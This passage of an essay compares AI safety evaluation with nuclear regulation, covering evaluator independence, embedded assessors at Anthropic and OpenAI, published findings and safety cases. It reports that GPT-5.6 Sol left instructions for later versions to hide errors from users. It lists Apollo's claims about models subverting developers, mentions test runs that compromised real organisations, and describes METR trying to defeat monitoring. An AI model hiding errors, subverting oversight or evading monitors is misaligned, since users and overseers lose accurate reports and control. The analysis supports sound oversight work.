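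The main cost is money, and its source can compromise evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator inside the company and will fund its work directly, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms in this role should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

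Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessment is also meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work.

Japan's nuclear regulators employed safety experts from industry, a practice known as *amaagari*, or "ascent to heaven". The Carnegie Endowment called those experts irreplaceable but thought NISA and JNES relied on them too much. Anyone who can evaluate an advanced AI model is also likely to have worked with the companies that build them, so excluding everyone with such ties would leave few evaluators. Public funding and disclosure of conflicts of interest are more realistic. METR's agreement to test Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, which removes one conflict but makes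 the work depend on other donors.

### Reviewers who can leave the agreed scope

The IAEA's 2007 team could not easily have pursued a question about tsunamis, because the agreed standards did not cover them. In AI, the nearest counterpart to a less restricted review is METR's work inside Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to speak to them as colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's publications but can ask METR to remove material in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design.

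METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

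Apollo's terms are tighter. Six people will spend four months on agreed claims, models and periods, and may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

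Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. The most serious restriction seems to be that assessors could meet only employees approved by the company. It took an informant to expose the false data at Hamaoka, and reviewers are less likely to hear from one under such a rule.

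A dispute at OpenAI shows how sensitive contact between a developer's staff and outside evaluators is. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI rejected that account, and the available statements don't settle who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would reduce what assessors learn whatever the reason for the dismissals.

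Greater freedom increases the risk of leaking trade secrets or dangerous information. It also leaves a small team less time for each thing it examines. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

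The search that Anthropic made in July gives an idea of the difficulty. Its 141,006 runs contained six that had compromised real organisations. If a reviewer reads a random share f of the runs, the chance of finding at least one of the six is about

1 − (1 − f)⁶.

| Share of runs read | Number of runs | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% |
| 40% | 56,402 | 95% |

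Six people each reading fifty runs a day would need about nine months to read 40% of the full set. A search for connections to outside addresses would be much faster, but the reviewers would first have to suspect that the network was open. They could also have an AI model screen the runs, but they would then miss whatever that model tended to miss.

Giving reviewers complete freedom is therefore of limited use. A workable rule might let them spend a fixed part of their time on any subject and request documents outside the agreed list. In 2007, one day of that time could have been enough to compare TEPCO's then-current tsunami height estimate with the one in its licence. Apollo has also promised to list the questions it could not assess, which takes almost no effort and would help the next reviewer decide where to start.

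### Findings with deadlines and published follow-up

Several of the IAEA's 2007 recommendations had no effect before the accident, and Japan took 13 years to resolve the criticism of its inspections. A finding is more useful if the company must answer it by a set date and readers can see the answer.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report comes closest to this. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of model use, whose sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

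Anthropic planned to change the report, so METR revised its review to cover the expected changes. METR (2026) published both versions of the review, explained the differences and promised another review if the final report differed in any way that mattered. Readers could follow the criticism and the response, which they could not do with NISA's handling of the 869 tsunami. But Anthropic cooperated voluntarily, and METR could not have forced it to meet a deadline.

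The accord does not require companies to correct faults either. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. It also mentions a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, created on 4 October. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, but that deadline does not apply to companies.

Published findings might still affect a company in court. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal weight in the United States, because judges can hold a company to reasonable practice even where its whole industry does less. Their example is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of duty. In the Fukushima case, by contrast,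 Justice Kanno gave great weight to the industry's normal precautions.

Under the American approach, an AI developer that ignored a published warning could find it harder to defend itself by citing common practice. This effect is uncertain and comes only after harm has occurred. A court also has to find that ignoring the warning led to the damage, and Japan's Supreme Court rejected the evacuees' claim on that point.

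Deadlines would cause problems too. A company that expects findings to count against it in court may share less with reviewers or remove more from their reports, and at present it can usually refuse the review. Short deadlines can lead to superficial fixes, but AI companies would still have to make corrections within weeks or months, since a correction that comes after the next model may be useless. A government could reduce the incentive to refuse by making reviews compulsory, as Japan did when it required reactors to pass the NRA's review before restarting. But compulsory review also gives operators a motive to falsify their data, as Hamaoka showed, so the rule would need to protect informants.

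### Safeguards for events beyond the assumed limits

European regulators made operators assume that their plants had lost power and cooling, however unlikely the operators thought this was. In an equivalent exercise for AI, developers would assume that a test network is open or that a model is working against them, then work out who would notice, how soon, and what those people could stop.

The nearest counterpart is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers developed it in nuclear energy and other dangerous industries, and researchers are adapting it to AI. OpenAI says its new assessments complement its own safety cases for training.

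Apollo's assignment at OpenAI has a similar structure. Its researchers will test four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The last claim comes closest to a safeguard that would work beyond the assumed limits, because OpenAI might still detect subversion if it had been wrong about the other three. But detection depends partly on the model's written reasoning showing what it is doing. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found while training GPT-5.6 Sol that the model had begun leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors from users. None of the four claims covers what OpenAI could do if it failed to detect an attempt.

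A safety case can also have the same gap as its design basis. The author lists the dangers, and a reviewer who checks only the argument may find every step sound even if a danger is missing. Japan's NSC made this mistake when it treated estimates of accidents starting inside a reactor as estimates of the whole risk. In its 2025 pilot review of a risk report, METR asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on. This is a good way to expose hidden premises, but METR could not publish the answers, and a developer's confirmation is weaker evidence than a test.

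Testing the safeguards directly avoids some of this difficulty. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed to another exercise in which METR tries to defeat OpenAI's monitoring systems. The exercise can show that a monitor fails even if people disagree about how likely a model is to misbehave, much as a stress test shows the water level at which a pump fails.

Extra safeguards slow research, and staff will learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. Complete isolation may also be impractical for some cyber tests because they need an internet connection. These drawbacks are hard to estimate from published evidence, but they would probably have been small for one protection against the fault at Irregular. The developers could have put their own alarm on traffic leaving the test networks and given someone outside Irregular the authority to stop a run. The alarm would have had to operate even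 though everyone believed the network was closed.
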